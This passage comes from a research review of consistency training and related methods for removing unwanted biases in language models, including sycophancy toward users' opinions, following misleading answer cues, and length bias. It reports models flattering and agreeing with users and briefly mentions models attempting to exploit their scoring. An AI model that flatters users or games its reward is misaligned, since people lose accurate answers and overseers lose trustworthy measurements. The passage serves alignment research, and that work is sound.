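| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy is statistically clear for activations, where only two of the 20 runs improved, but not for outputs, where seven did. Neither result for the spurious feature is statistically clear.

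The sycophancy results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani note that their models were already sycophantic, so even answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic, and consistency training spread the behaviour. They also suggest that consistency training removes fragile habits and strengthens stable ones, since sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement while attempts to exploit the scoring varied widely. Averaged across methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a base Llama model but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version. Preference training before consistency training may therefore offer some protection.

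### Ignoring cues that are right

Cues are sometimes correct. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tests four consistency methods, including the two above, by training two small open models. The cue was a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much.

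Whether this is a fault depends on how reliable the cue is. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and each of three other answers about 13%, and a user suggests B. If such users are right 80% of the time, B's probability should rise to about 65%. If they are right only a quarter of the time, the suggestion is no better than a guess and the model should keep A. Consistency training teaches the model to keep A in both cases. IRM makes the same trade-off when it gives up a useful feature because the feature's reliability varies.

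Gupta and colleagues tried to make one of the methods selective by using the correct answers to choose its training targets. This mostly weakened the method's effect on both right and wrong cues. But only 239 of the 1,213 training cues were right, about 20%, which is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The training data therefore gave little evidence that suggestions can be useful, so the experiment doesn't rule out selective training. Gupta and colleagues mention a reinforcement learning study in which half the cues were right and the models kept their performance when the cue was correct.

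The improvement also depended on the cue's position, which in the original training was always before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, activation training removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong cues. Training on outputs with cues in several positions also worked for cues at the end, although in the larger model it halved the effect for cues at the front. Most of the remaining errors still passed through the same few attention heads as before training, so the methods had apparently weakened a mechanism for following cues without removing it.

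### What each method requires

| Method | What developers have to supply | What it can do that a penalty can't | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | The group of each comparison, and of each user if groups want different things | Protect a small group without treating its values as spurious | The spurious feature helps in every group, or the worst group is just noisier |
| Tie training | Pairs that are equally good but differ in irrelevant ways | Remove a feature that behaves the same way in every environment, even if nobody has named it | The judge of the ties has the same bias |
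| Consistency training | Prompts with and without a cue, and good answers to the clean ones | Set a separate target for every prompt | The clean answer is bad, or the cue is informative |

Ties are the most direct way to correct a bias towards long answers. Group weights don't help if every group's data favour length, and consistency training doesn't apply because length is a property of the response, not the prompt. Consistency training is easier to set up for a bias towards agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, since adding an opinion to a prompt is simpler than finding two answers of equal quality.

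The requirements also differ in how easily developers can check them. Developers can test a model on clean prompts before training and discard the prompts it answers badly. Irpan and colleagues did this by keeping only harmful requests that the model refused in plain form. With group labels, developers can measure whether a feature's link to the preferred response changes between groups. True ties are the hardest to verify, because a second judge who agrees that two answers are equal may share the first judge's bias.
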